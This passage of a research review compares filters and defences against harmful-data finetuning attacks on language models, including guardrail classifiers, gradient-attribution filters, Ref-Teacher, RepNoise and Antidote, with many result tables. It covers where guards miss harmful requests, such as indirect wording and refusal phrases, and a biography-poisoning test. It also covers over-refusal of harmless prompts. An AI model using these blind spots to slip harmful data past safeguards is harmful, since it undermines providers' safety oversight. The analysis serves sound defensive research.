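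Tuning also made the guard flag more harmless questions that contain violent words, such as how to kill a Python process. The share it flagged rose from 0.4% to 13.7%, because such words had appeared only in the harmful training examples. A provider that tunes a guard on BeaverTails and Alpaca runs the same risk, since Alpaca's everyday instructions probably contain few violent words.

When Karne added a ready-made set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, the guard became worse at catching harmful requests than it had been before tuning. The safe prompts were mostly indirect in style, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe. Writing harmful and harmless requests in the same range of styles worked better, because style then no longer predicted the label. This raised recall on the unseen benchmarks by 11 percentage points. Adding harmless requests that contained violent words,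 along with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, reduced false positives on the Python type of question to 4.8%.

A finetuned guardrail classifier can probably match a specially trained teacher model on prompts like those it was trained on, but training on a few thousand prompts from one source does not make either model accurate in general.

### Finding a few harmful examples in a large file

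The comparison by Ham and colleagues uses only prompts. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whole training examples in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They mixed either 97 unsafe conversations from ToxicChat or about 65 from XSTest-Response into 41,573 ordinary conversations. XSTest-Response contains answers to questions that sound dangerous, though only some are. Each mixture also contained more than 100 harmful prompts with safe answers, such as refusals. By these counts, about 0.2% of the examples were unsafe, although the paper reports less than 0.025%.

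They compared their filter DABUF, which ranks examples by the similarity of their gradients to those of known unsafe examples, with three guards and with GradSafe. GradSafe also uses gradients, but it looks at how a model would have to change to comply with a prompt and ignores the actual answer. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and the F1 when each filter removes its 100 top-ranked examples, all in per cent:

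| Filter | AUPRC, ToxicChat | AUPRC, XSTest | F1, ToxicChat | F1, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DABUF with Llama-3-8B | 52.0 | 74.1 | 51.8 | 68.7 |
| DABUF with Gemma-2-9B | 49.1 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| WildGuard | 44.5 | 85.9 | 46.7 | 71.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 30.3 | 82.5 | 33.5 | 68.7 |
| GradSafe | 30.7 | 47.3 | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 11.7 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 22.9 |

These scores are better than they look. A filter that ranked examples at random would have an AUPRC of about 0.2%. On XSTest, even a perfect filter could reach an F1 of only about 80%, because it has to remove 100 examples when only about 65 are unsafe.

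DABUF leads on ToxicChat and WildGuard leads on XSTest, but each had an advantage on the dataset where it leads. DABUF started from about 30 known unsafe examples like those in ToxicChat, which gave it information about what is labeled unsafe in that dataset, while the guards had only their own lists of harms. WildGuard's developers also created XSTest-Response, and Pan and colleagues attribute the guards' success on it to explicit harms that resemble the guards' training data.

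DABUF depends heavily on its labelled examples. When Pan and colleagues replaced them with unsafe answers that the finetuned Llama-3-8B had produced, the AUPRC fell from 52.0% to 4.7% on ToxicChat and from 74.1% to 35.4% on XSTest. With just twenty good examples, DABUF beat Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on ToxicChat. As with Ref-Teacher, much of its advantage over a zero-shot guard seems to be due to a modest number of labelled examples from the right source.

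DABUF can also look for harms outside the categories that guards cover. In another test, Pan and colleagues took 150 biographies of female physicians, changed the recorded occupation to nurse, and mixed them with 10,000 correct biographies. Of the 100 examples that DABUF ranked highest, 61 were altered biographies when it used Llama-3-8B and 67 when it used Gemma-2-9B. Removing those 100 examples would still leave more than half of the altered biographies in the data, but a standard guard would have had no reason to flag any of them.

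One result suggests that detection scores don't fully predict how safe a model will be after finetuning. On XSTest, DABUF with Llama-3-8B and Llama Guard 3 had identical precision and recall, each removing 57 unsafe examples and 43 safe ones. When Pan and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B, the model complied with 5% of unsafe test prompts after DABUF's filtering. After Llama Guard 3's filtering it complied with 50%, the same as with no filtering. The two filters must have removed different examples. The test had only 20 prompts, though, so these rates represent 1 and 10 harmful answers.

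### Refusals in the harmless data

A larger comparison shows how much the harmless data matters. The *DATE-LM* benchmark uses 10,000 ordinary conversations with 66 to 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench. It has two versions, one with only ordinary harmless data and one that adds 66 to 121 harmful prompts with safe answers. These are the average AUPRC scores over the three unsafe datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model for the activation and gradient methods:

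| Method | Ordinary data only | With safe answers added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| GradSafe | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

A filter that compares each example's activations with those of 10 to 30 known unsafe examples is almost perfect and beats every guardrail classifier when the data contains no refusals or similar safe answers. Adding about a hundred such answers to a file of 10,000 examples cuts the filter's score to 0.585, while the best guardrail classifiers' scores barely change.

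A refusal to explain bomb-making shares its subject and much of its wording with an answer that explains it, so similarity methods rank both highly. *DATE-LM* confirms this, finding many of the safe answers among the attribution methods' top 100 examples. The effect is strongest on JailbreakBench, where several gradient methods scored a perfect 1.000 with smaller models, but none exceeded 0.6 once the safe answers were present.

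A customer whose file contains refusals would therefore do better with a good guardrail classifier. Similarity methods do best when the user's data contains no refusals, as in the usual finetuning experiment. Ref-Teacher was not in this benchmark, but it would tend to remove the refusals too because it looks only at prompts.

ToxicChat is again the exception. With the safe answers included, activation similarity scored 0.602 on it, compared with 0.551 for WildGuard and 0.423 for Llama Guard 3. In both this benchmark and the DABUF experiments, a model-guided method led on ToxicChat, while WildGuard led on XSTest. ToxicChat comes from real users, and its definition of unsafe content may match the guards' categories less closely. Inan and colleagues' tuning experiment supports this explanation, since Llama Guard could learn ToxicChat's policy from about a thousand examples.

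Guardrail classifiers also vary too much to rank as a group. The gap between WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation model is larger than that between WildGuard and most of the model-guided filters. A provider's choice of guard may therefore matter more than its choice between a guard and a model-guided filter.

### How accurate are guards in 2026?

Newer systems do very well on familiar benchmarks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a general decision model that returns a probability for any judgment a developer describes. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 517 of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 181 of 200 from XSTest. It also flagged 24 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, such as "What is suicide?"

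These counts give a recall of 97%, a false positive rate of 9.6% and an F1 of 97%. The best F1, 97.1%, came at a threshold of 0.60, which the researchers chose using the same prompts they tested on. But almost three quarters of those prompts were harmful, which raises F1. If only 1% were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 17%. Jev should do better than this on an ordinary customer's file, because XSTest's safe prompts are meant to sound dangerous.

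The benchmark of harmful prompts also affects how reliable a threshold appears. Jev gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold catches them. XSTest's unsafe prompts averaged 0.87, and the share caught depended much more on the threshold. A provider that tuned its filter on AdvBench alone could set the threshold too high without noticing.

Karne used a stricter and probably more realistic standard, setting each filter's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The test covered four text guards (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard) and three filters that read the activations of the model they protect (two probes and a new implementation of Latent Guard). All four text guards nearly always ranked plainly worded harmful requests above ordinary prompts, with AUROC scores of 0.94 to 1.00.

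These scores are weak evidence of whether a filter catches the harmful requests that the model would fail to refuse. Karne put each of 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Every filter caught a smaller share of the answered requests than of the refused ones. The difference ranged from slight to severe, and loosening the thresholds did not eliminate it. The gap doesn't show up in an ordinary benchmark because the model refuses most of the requests in it.

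The likely cause is that the model and the filters both rely on how openly a request states its aim. When requests were worded less explicitly but kept the same intent, the model's internal signal of harm weakened, it complied more often, and the guards flagged fewer requests. To test this explanation, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction associated with more explicit wording, without changing the text, and the guard began to flag requests it had passed. A direction computed from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so the guard was responding partly to how explicit the wording was.

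The probes and Latent Guard, which read the model's activations, had wider gaps than most of the text guards. This qualifies Zhao and colleagues' finding that Latent Guard was better than Llama Guard 3 at catching harmful requests that Llama3 had accepted. On the least explicit requests, Karne's version of Latent Guard also beat Llama Guard 3, but it was well behind WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard 3 may be a weak baseline for such requests, and Ham and colleagues also used it for comparison.

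### The same blind spot in a finetuning service

Karne studied live requests, where a filter adds nothing by catching a prompt that the model would refuse anyway. In finetuning, catching such a prompt is valuable, because training the model on it with an answer that complies wears down refusals. A prompt that the model already answers probably changes its behaviour less, because training has less to alter. The overlap between what filters catch and what the model refuses may therefore be less of a problem in a finetuning service than in a chatbot, although nobody has tested this by finetuning on the requests that the filters missed.

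Karne's guards were given only the requests, but a finetuning provider also has the answers before training starts. A guard that checks both may catch an indirectly worded question because its answer is openly harmful. Ref-Teacher does not check the answers, so it cannot catch harmful examples this way.

### Combining a guard with a model-guided filter

Using two filters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of harmful examples and removes 1% of harmless ones, and the provider drops anything either flags. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful examples and remove about 2% of harmless ones. If they miss the same harmful examples, the provider still misses 20% and may remove twice as many harmless ones as a single filter would.

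Karne's results are closer to the second case. Of 21 pairs of filters, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When the two filters in a pair together had to stay within the 1% limit on false positives, flagging whatever either one flagged never beat the best single filter. Averaging their scores beat it for only one pair. Adding an activation-based prompt filter to a guard that reads the same prompt is therefore unlikely to help much.

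DABUF combines the two kinds of filter by using Llama Guard 3 to find the target examples for its ranking. Compared with Llama Guard 3 alone, this raised AUPRC with Llama-3-8B from 30.3% to 52.0% on ToxicChat, where the guard is weak, but lowered it from 82.5% to 74.1% on XSTest, where the guard is already strong.

A filter can also settle uncertain prompts by checking an answer to them. Cognetti and Krishnamachari had Jev block prompts that scored at least 0.9 and pass those below 0.3. For prompts in between, a small language model wrote an answer and Jev judged the answer instead. Of 970 prompts, 79 needed this second check. This check blocked 13 answers, of which a manual review found 7 harmful and 6 safe. Jev received each answer without its question, which may explain some of the mistakes, such as blocking advice on choking an opponent in judo. A provider could give the guard the complete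 training example.

The most promising combination may use a guard to correct a similarity filter's false positives. Similarity methods wrongly rank refusals as unsafe, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 mostly don't. A provider could rank a file by activation similarity, then use a guard to check whether each highly ranked answer is a refusal and restore those that are. The provider would still need a way to catch harmful answers that include a refusal phrase, since Feng and colleagues found that many guards classify these as safe.

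## What share of a dataset do filters remove, and at what cost?

The share of a customer's file that a filter removes depends on the filter's recall, its false positive rate, and how much of the file is harmful. The same filter can remove mostly harmful examples from one file and mostly harmless ones from another.

### Two formulas

Suppose that a share p of a file is harmful and that the filter has recall r and false positive rate f. It removes a share r of the harmful examples and a share f of the harmless ones, so

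share removed = p r + (1 − p) f

The filter keeps p(1 − r) harmful and (1 − p)(1 − f) harmless examples, both as shares of the original file. The harmful share of the remaining data is therefore

q = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For the moderation model that Huang and colleagues measured (r = 92.3%, f = 3.64%), q is 0.9% at p = 0.1.

The second formula is easier to read as odds:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

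Filtering multiplies the odds that an example is harmful by (1 − r)/(1 − f), where r is the share of harmful examples removed and f is the share of harmless examples removed. For this moderation model, the factor is 0.08. If a filter removed examples at random, r would equal f, so the factor would be 1 and the odds would not change.

If a share p of a file's n examples is harmful and a filter has recall r, np(1 − r) harmful examples get through. At p = 0.1, the moderation model would miss 77 in a file of 10,000. To miss only ten, the number that Qi and colleagues used on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a filter would need a recall of 99%. A guard's recall can be well below that even on openly harmful finetuning data. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100 such examples.

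### What Ref-Teacher removes on each task

Ham and colleagues measured their teacher's error rates on the files that they used for finetuning, with p = 0.1 and the threshold τ at 0.9. AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions, and the other three datasets each cover one task. The last three columns apply the formulas to a file of 1,000 examples:

| Harmless data | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Share removed (%) | Harmless examples lost, of 900 | Harmful share left (%) |
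|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100.0 | 2.30 | 12.1 | 21 | 0 |
| SST2 | 99.9 | 4.70 | 14.2 | 42 | 0.01 |
| AG News | 99.9 | 0.14 | 10.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| AlpacaEval | 99.9 | 22.96 | 30.7 | 207 | 0.01 |

A perfect filter would remove 10% of each file. The teacher comes close on AG News, but on AlpacaEval it removes three times as much, and two thirds of what it removes is harmless. If a customer uploaded a set of similar instructions with no harmful prompts (p = 0), the teacher would still remove 23% of it, which is its false positive rate.

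The teacher misses about one harmful prompt in every ten files of this size. Ham and colleagues deliberately discard everything it flags because they think even a few harmful examples could damage safety. A higher threshold would remove somewhat fewer prompts. In their separate test on GSM8K, with τ at 0.965, the teacher removed 0.8% of the mathematics problems and still caught 99.8% of harmful prompts.

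### Why general instructions suffer most

Mathematics problems, film-review excerpts and news stories each have a uniform style that is very different from that of BeaverTails questions. General instructions are harder to separate from BeaverTails questions because both are open-ended requests on any subject.

A likely reason the teacher removes some AlpacaEval prompts is that its only training examples of harmless prompts came from Alpaca. It may have learned to recognize Alpaca prompts better than harmless prompts in general. It removed just 0.2% of the Alpaca prompts held back from training, but AlpacaEval's prompts come from elsewhere, despite the name. The teacher probably doesn't remove them mainly because they sound dangerous. The harmless prompts in JailbreakBench are on similar topics to its harmful ones, yet the teacher's F1 scores imply that it removed at most 14% of them (if the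 test was balanced), even at the much stricter threshold of 0.

A standard guard removes far fewer of these instructions. In *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an untuned Llama Guard 3 rejected 11 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts meant to provoke unnecessary refusals. The study screened encrypted chat prompts, but the encryption changed only 0.3% of the tested filters' decisions.

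The guard's low false positive rate comes with lower recall on the harmful data that Ham and colleagues used. Its F1 on BeaverTails implied that it caught only 47% to 59% of the harmful prompts. The AlpacaEval file in their experiment had 700 prompts, of which about 70 would be harmful at p = 0.1. At these rates, the two filters would do the following:

| Filter | Harmless prompts lost, of 630 | Harmful prompts left, of 70 | Harmful share left (%) |
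|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-Teacher | 145 | 0 or 1 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 3, zero-shot | 9 | 29–37 | 4–6 |

An honest customer would prefer the guard here, and a provider worried about attacks would prefer the teacher.

The teacher's removal rate is unusually high for a filter that uses a model's internals. Min and colleagues also tested GradSafe and JBShield, a filter that compares a prompt's activations with one direction for harmful content and another for jailbreaks. GradSafe rejected 3 of the 1,805 harmless prompts and JBShield rejected 1. But averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, JBShield caught 23% of the attack prompts and GradSafe 38%, compared with 61% for Llama Guard. A filter that flags almost nothing will have a low false positive rate, so the removal rate is of little use without the recall.

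When Ham and colleagues tested the teacher on 500 SST2 prompts, every one had a similarity of −0.92 or less to the refusal feature. A threshold of 0.9 should therefore have removed almost none, but during finetuning the teacher removed 4.7%, or about 24 in every 500. They do not explain the difference. They may have worded the prompts differently in the two tests or trained the teacher again in between. If the wording was responsible, a provider can't predict how much data the filter will remove from the customer's task alone.

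### When almost nothing in the file is harmful

Most customers' files are probably far cleaner than 10% harmful. The ToxicChat mixture that Pan and colleagues used to test DABUF is closer to what a provider might see. By their counts, it has 97 unsafe examples among 41,797, or 0.23%. Suppose that a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
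| Unsafe | 87 | 10 | 97 |
| Safe | 417 | 41,283 | 41,700 |
| Total | 504 | 41,293 | 41,797 |

The filter removes only 1.2% of the file, but five out of six removed examples are safe. For at least half of them to be unsafe, the false positive rate must satisfy

f ≤ p r / (1 − p)

This limit is 0.21% for the ToxicChat mixture. In the usual experiment, with p = 0.1 and the same recall, it would be 10%.

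Losing 417 of 41,700 safe examples at random would hardly matter, but a filter's mistakes are seldom random. Pan and colleagues included 127 harmful prompts with safe answers in the mixture because earlier research had found that such examples make models safer. A filter could delete all 127 and no other safe examples, and its false positive rate would be only 0.3%.

Llama Guard 3, used to find DABUF's targets in each mixture, always flagged well under 200 of the more than 40,000 examples. Even if every flag was wrong, removing the flagged examples would lose less than 0.5% of the file, all of it harmless.

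A provider could have a person check the flagged examples before deleting any, as the researchers did. Checking the 504 examples in the table would take about four hours at half a minute each. False positives would then take up staff time instead of causing data loss, but staff would have to read part of the customer's file.

To compare filters, Pan and colleagues removed the 100 examples that each one ranked as most unsafe. On the ToxicChat mixture, the counts were:

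| Filter | Unsafe removed | Safe removed | Unsafe left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 16 | 84 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33 | 67 | 64 |
| WildGuard | 46 | 54 | 51 |
| DABUF with Llama-3-8B | 51 | 49 | 46 |

Removing a fixed 100 examples limits the loss to 0.24% of the file, however bad the filter is. But the researchers knew that the file contained about 100 unsafe examples, and a provider would not know the number. Removing 100 examples would leave at least 900 unsafe ones if the file contained 1,000, and would remove only safe ones if it contained none.

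### Does the model get worse at its task?

On GSM8K, losing a few harmless examples should make little difference. When Ham and colleagues enlarged the user's file from 1,000 to 1,500 examples, keeping a tenth of it harmful, the accuracy of plain finetuning rose from 40.6% to 42.9%. The extra data included 450 mathematics problems, so accuracy rose by about half a percentage point per hundred problems. At that rate, losing the 21 problems that the teacher removes would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points. Even losing 23% of the problems, as on AlpacaEval, would lower it by only about one point.

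Effects this small are hard to measure. The GSM8K test had 872 problems, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points at these accuracies. When Ham and colleagues tested each component, adding the filter without alignment distillation lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 47.3%. With distillation, adding the filter raised it from 46.6% to 49.0%. They attribute the loss from filtering alone to overfitting and having less user data, but chance could also explain it. Accuracy varied between 46.2% and 49.0% as they moved the threshold from 0 to 0.9, with no steady trend, even though a lower threshold can only remove more data.

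The teacher removes the most data from AlpacaEval, which also has the weakest test of how losing data affects the model. The model trained with the teacher scored 34.6%, compared with 32.7% for plain finetuning, a difference of about two answers on the 122 test prompts. The teacher's method also changes the training in other ways, so the result does not isolate that effect.

Hu and colleagues found similarly small changes when they filtered files with 1,000 task examples and 100 harmful ones. ARC is a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. The table gives task performance in per cent, on 100 test cases each:

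| Task | Before finetuning | No filter | OpenAI Moderation | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 75 | 92 | 90 | 91 |
| GSM8K | 86 | 83 | 85 | 87 |
| ARC, easy | 87 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| ARC, challenge | 74 | 81 | 82 | 79 |

No filter changed performance by more than four points, and some changes were gains. With 100 test cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Filtering with Llama Guard also had a negligible effect on dialogue summaries, lowering the score from 0.53 to 0.52.

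### The large losses with Antidote

The 2026 revision of Ham and colleagues' paper contains much larger losses. They tuned Llama Guard 3 on the teacher's training data, used it to filter the user's file, and then applied other researchers' defences. For plain finetuning on GSM8K, the filter made little difference to accuracy. But with Antidote, a defence that prunes weights linked to harmful answers after finetuning, accuracy fell sharply on two tasks:

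| Task | Antidote alone (%) | Antidote with filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.1 | 81.5 |
| AG News | 85.7 | 63.3 |

In the first version of the paper, each of these tests had 1,000 examples. With that many examples, drops of 12 and 22 points are far too large to come from the choice of test examples, but an unlucky training run could still have caused them.

Ham and colleagues' explanation for filtering in general, less data and more overfitting, seems too weak to account for these two results. They say the tuned guard filters about as accurately as the teacher, which removes 1 of 900 harmless examples from AG News and 42 of 900 from SST2. If the guard removes similar numbers, it leaves nearly all the useful data in place. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, filtering AG News with OpenAI's moderation model lowered accuracy by only two points. The model Hu and colleagues trained also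 classified 75% of the articles correctly before any finetuning, compared with 63.3% for Antidote's model after finetuning, though theirs was newer and already instruction-tuned.

The cause may be the combination of filtering and pruning. Antidote removes weights that it identifies as important for harmful answers. If a model has never trained on harmful examples, finetuning hasn't created many such weights, and Antidote may instead remove ones the model needs for its task. Ham and colleagues do not discuss this possibility or report in their main text how much of each file the tuned guard removed. Until someone measures that, the two results are a reason to test a filter together with the other defences a provider plans to use, but only weak evidence that filtering itself harms accuracy.

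### Missing removal counts

Hu and colleagues compare GradShield with Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation model, but they do not report false positive rates or how many examples any of the three removed, even in the appendix. The closest figure they give is that, in files that were 90% harmful, fewer than 15% of the remaining examples were still candidates for removal after two rounds of filtering.

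When GradShield fits a single bell curve, its threshold sets a rough upper limit on the share of a dataset it removes. The threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, and by Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + 2²), or a fifth, of any set of numbers can lie above that point. For a file of 1,100 examples, the limit is 220. If GradShield caught all 100 harmful examples, it could therefore have removed at most 120 of the 1,000 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 12%. This limit does not apply when GradShield fits a mixture of two curves.

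The summary scores could have stayed stable even if a filter had removed most of the harmless summaries, because that task needs so little data.

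## Does filtering alone account for the safety gains that defences report?

In the usual experiment, filtering alone accounts for nearly all of the gain, as long as the filter is accurate. The first version of Ham and colleagues' paper could not show this, because it compared Ref-Teacher, which drops harmful examples, with defences that trained on all of them. At p = 0.5, the other models trained on 500 harmful examples, while Ref-Teacher's trained on at most one. The first version also included files in which every example was harmful. On these, plain finetuning had a harmful score of 76.7 and Ref-Teacher 1.3, but the filter would have removed every example in the file, leaving only the provider's own safety examples to train on.

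In the 2026 revision, Ham and colleagues apply a filter before every competing defence, which lets readers separate the filter's contribution from the rest.

### Defences that train on the whole file

Most of the competing defences change the model or the training procedure and leave the data alone. Three of them prepare the model before any customer data arrives:

- RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, so that finetuning cannot easily restore harmful abilities.
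- *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) adds small disturbances to the activations during safety training, so that the model learns to stay safe when finetuning shifts them.
- *Booster* (2024) simulates a training step on harmful data and limits how much that step would lower the loss on harmful answers.

The other four act during or after finetuning:

- LDIFS, from *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), keeps the model's internal features close to what they were before finetuning.
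- SafeInstruct, from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), mixes a small number of safety examples into the finetuning data.
- *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data, with a penalty that limits how far the weights drift in each phase.
- *Antidote* (2024) removes the weights that matter most for harmful answers once finetuning is over.

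These are the harmful scores for six of them without a filter. The model is Llama3-8B, the task is GSM8K, and "plain finetuning" means safety training followed by finetuning with no further defence. The last column is finetuning accuracy, averaged over the four harmful ratios:

| Defence | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | Average | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
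| RepNoise | 2.7 | 29.9 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 43.8 | 36.7 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 5.4 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| Booster | 2.3 | 5.9 | 65.1 | 75.0 | 37.1 | 44.1 |
| LDIFS | 1.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 16.4 |
| SafeInstruct | 1.0 | 6.4 | 30.9 | 53.7 | 23.0 | 41.9 |
| Lisa | 1.4 | 5.3 | 25.9 | 49.2 | 20.4 | 37.8 |

Every model is safe after finetuning on clean data. At p = 0.3, only LDIFS keeps the harmful score under 25, but the model learns very little from finetuning. It solves 16.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 14.2% for Llama3-8B without finetuning. LDIFS seems to protect safety mainly by preventing the model from changing.

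RepNoise does worse than no defence in this table, although it did well in its creators' tests. Its loss has three parts:

L = ℓ_harmless + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_harmful

Lowering L keeps the model good at harmless text, moves its activations on harmful text towards noise, and makes harmful answers less probable. Rosati and colleagues then finetuned Llama-2-7b-chat protected with RepNoise on 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. At three learning rates, a classifier gave the finetuned model an average harmfulness score of 0.12 or 0.13, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 without RepNoise. Vaccine gave no protection in the same test.

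The two papers use different models and training settings, and *Antibody* (2026), which presents another defence, warns that some methods work only with certain finetuning settings. RepNoise also depends on which layers are trained. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that freezing the lower layers removes almost all of RepNoise's protection, while freezing the upper layers has little effect.

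Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise for attackers who have the model's weights and whose data nobody can filter. A poor result in a finetuning service is therefore weak evidence about whether RepNoise is useful for open models. Conversely, every example in their own attack was harmful, so a good filter would have left a provider with nothing to train on.

### How far some defences get without a filter

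When only a tenth of the file is harmful, some of these defences provide much of the protection without removing anything. The first version of Ham and colleagues' paper reports these harmful scores at p = 0.1, apparently from single runs:

| Task and model | Plain finetuning | Booster | Lisa | Ref-Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3-8B | 16.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| SST2, Llama3-8B | 33.5 | 9.2 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
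| AG News, Llama3-8B | 28.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, Gemma2-9B | 26.4 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2-7B | 37.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Booster achieves between 67% and 96% of Ref-Teacher's improvement in these five tests, but its protection fails when there are more harmful examples. On GSM8K with Llama3-8B, its score rose from 5.9 to 65.1 when p went from 0.1 to 0.3. With p still at 0.1, enlarging the file to 2,500 examples raised the score to 62.6, which is about as bad as no defence. In the larger file, Lisa scored 12.8 and Ref-Teacher stayed at 1.0.

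A likely reason is that Booster makes each harmful example less damaging but doesn't limit how many there are, so the damage still accumulates if training takes enough harmful steps. A filter that catches nearly everything keeps the number of harmful examples close to zero in all of these files.

### Adding a filter to every defence

For the filtered comparison, Ham and colleagues removed the examples that their tuned Llama Guard 3 flagged and ran each defence on the rest. Averaged over p from 0 to 0.5, the harmful score of plain finetuning fell from 36.8 to 1.7. The seven other defences scored between 1.0 and 2.2, and Ref-Teacher, with its own filter, scored 0.9.

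Ref-Teacher's complete method therefore improves on unfiltered plain finetuning by 35.9 points, and adding only a filter improves on it by 35.1. The filter's share of the gain is

(36.8 − 1.7) / (36.8 − 0.9) = 35.1 / 35.9 ≈ 98%

The remaining difference is eight harmful answers in a thousand.

The defences score so similarly after filtering because a perfect filter leaves only clean data. On clean data without filtering (p = 0), plain finetuning scores 2.2 and the six defences in the table score between 1.0 and 2.7, and the filtered scores are in almost the same range. Plain finetuning does slightly better after filtering than on a full clean file, possibly because the filtered files are smaller and training on them changes the model less.

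Before filtering, the averages for those six defences spanned 37 points. After filtering, the averages for all seven, including Antidote, were within 1.2 points of each other. The defences therefore differed mostly in how well they withstood harmful examples that a provider could have removed. Adding one of the seven to this filter lowers the harmful score by at most 0.7 points compared with filtering alone, and at least one raises it slightly.

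Some of the defences also reduce accuracy in ways that a filter cannot prevent. Vaccine solved only 22.9% of the mathematics problems even with no harmful data (p = 0), compared with 41.1% for plain finetuning. Antidote lost much of its accuracy on SST2 and AG News when combined with the filter.

### Safety examples can do much of the same work

A share of 98% suggests that little else could have produced the gain, but safety data alone comes close. Ham and colleagues skipped the initial safety training and finetuned the base model directly on 1,000 user examples mixed with 1,000 safety examples. They used no filter and no teacher. The revision contains two sets of harmful scores that appear to describe this setup, and they differ:

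| Harmful ratio p | Plain finetuning | Base model with safety data, motivating test | Base model with safety data, main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 57.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 71.3 | 15.7 | 7.3 |
| Average | 36.8 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

Without removing any harmful examples, safety data achieves 94% of Ref-Teacher's gain based on the main comparison's average of 3.1, or about 87% based on the other set. These percentages cannot be added to the filter's 98% because safety data or filtering alone would prevent most of the damage. Whichever one a researcher adds first will therefore appear to account for most of the gain.

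But they are not equally reliable. In both sets the harmful score rises steeply at p = 0.5, whereas Ref-Teacher scored 0.9 at that level in the first version. Half of the provider's safety data is refusals, so 1,000 safety examples presumably include about 500 refusals. These outnumber the harmful answers five to one at p = 0.1 but only equal them at p = 0.5. A provider that relied on safety data alone might have to add more of it when a file contained more harmful examples, without knowing how many there were.

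The timing of the safety examples matters a great deal. These results compare the two-stage procedure with mixing everything together, averaged over the same four ratios (using the scores from the motivating test):

| Safety data | When the model trains on it | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | Before the user's data | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| 5,000 examples | Before the user's data | 39.7 | 40.6 |
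| 10,000 examples | Before the user's data | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| 1,000 examples | Together with the user's data | 5.7 | 46.5 |

Training on a thousand safety examples during finetuning protects the model far better than training on ten thousand beforehand. Refusals included during finetuning produce updates that counteract those from the harmful answers in the customer's file, whereas nothing counteracts them if all the refusals came earlier.

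SafeInstruct uses the same idea but did much worse, with an average harmful score of 23.0, possibly because it added too few safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding just 3% safety examples substantially improved safety when finetuning models such as LLaMA, but they were training on ordinary instructions. In a 1,000-example file, 3% is 30 safety examples, which is few compared with 100 harmful examples and very few compared with 500.

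They also found that training on too much safety data makes the model refuse harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The harmful score cannot reveal this, because a model that refused everything would score 0. Accuracy on mathematics problems would not reveal it either, since those problems rarely resemble dangerous requests.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Ref-Teacher's main remaining advantage over filtered plain finetuning is accuracy, at 47.0% against 41.3%. Neither the filter nor the distillation seems necessary for this gain, because the base model trained with safety data reached 46.5% without either. The 0.5-point difference is too small to mean much on a test of 872 problems.

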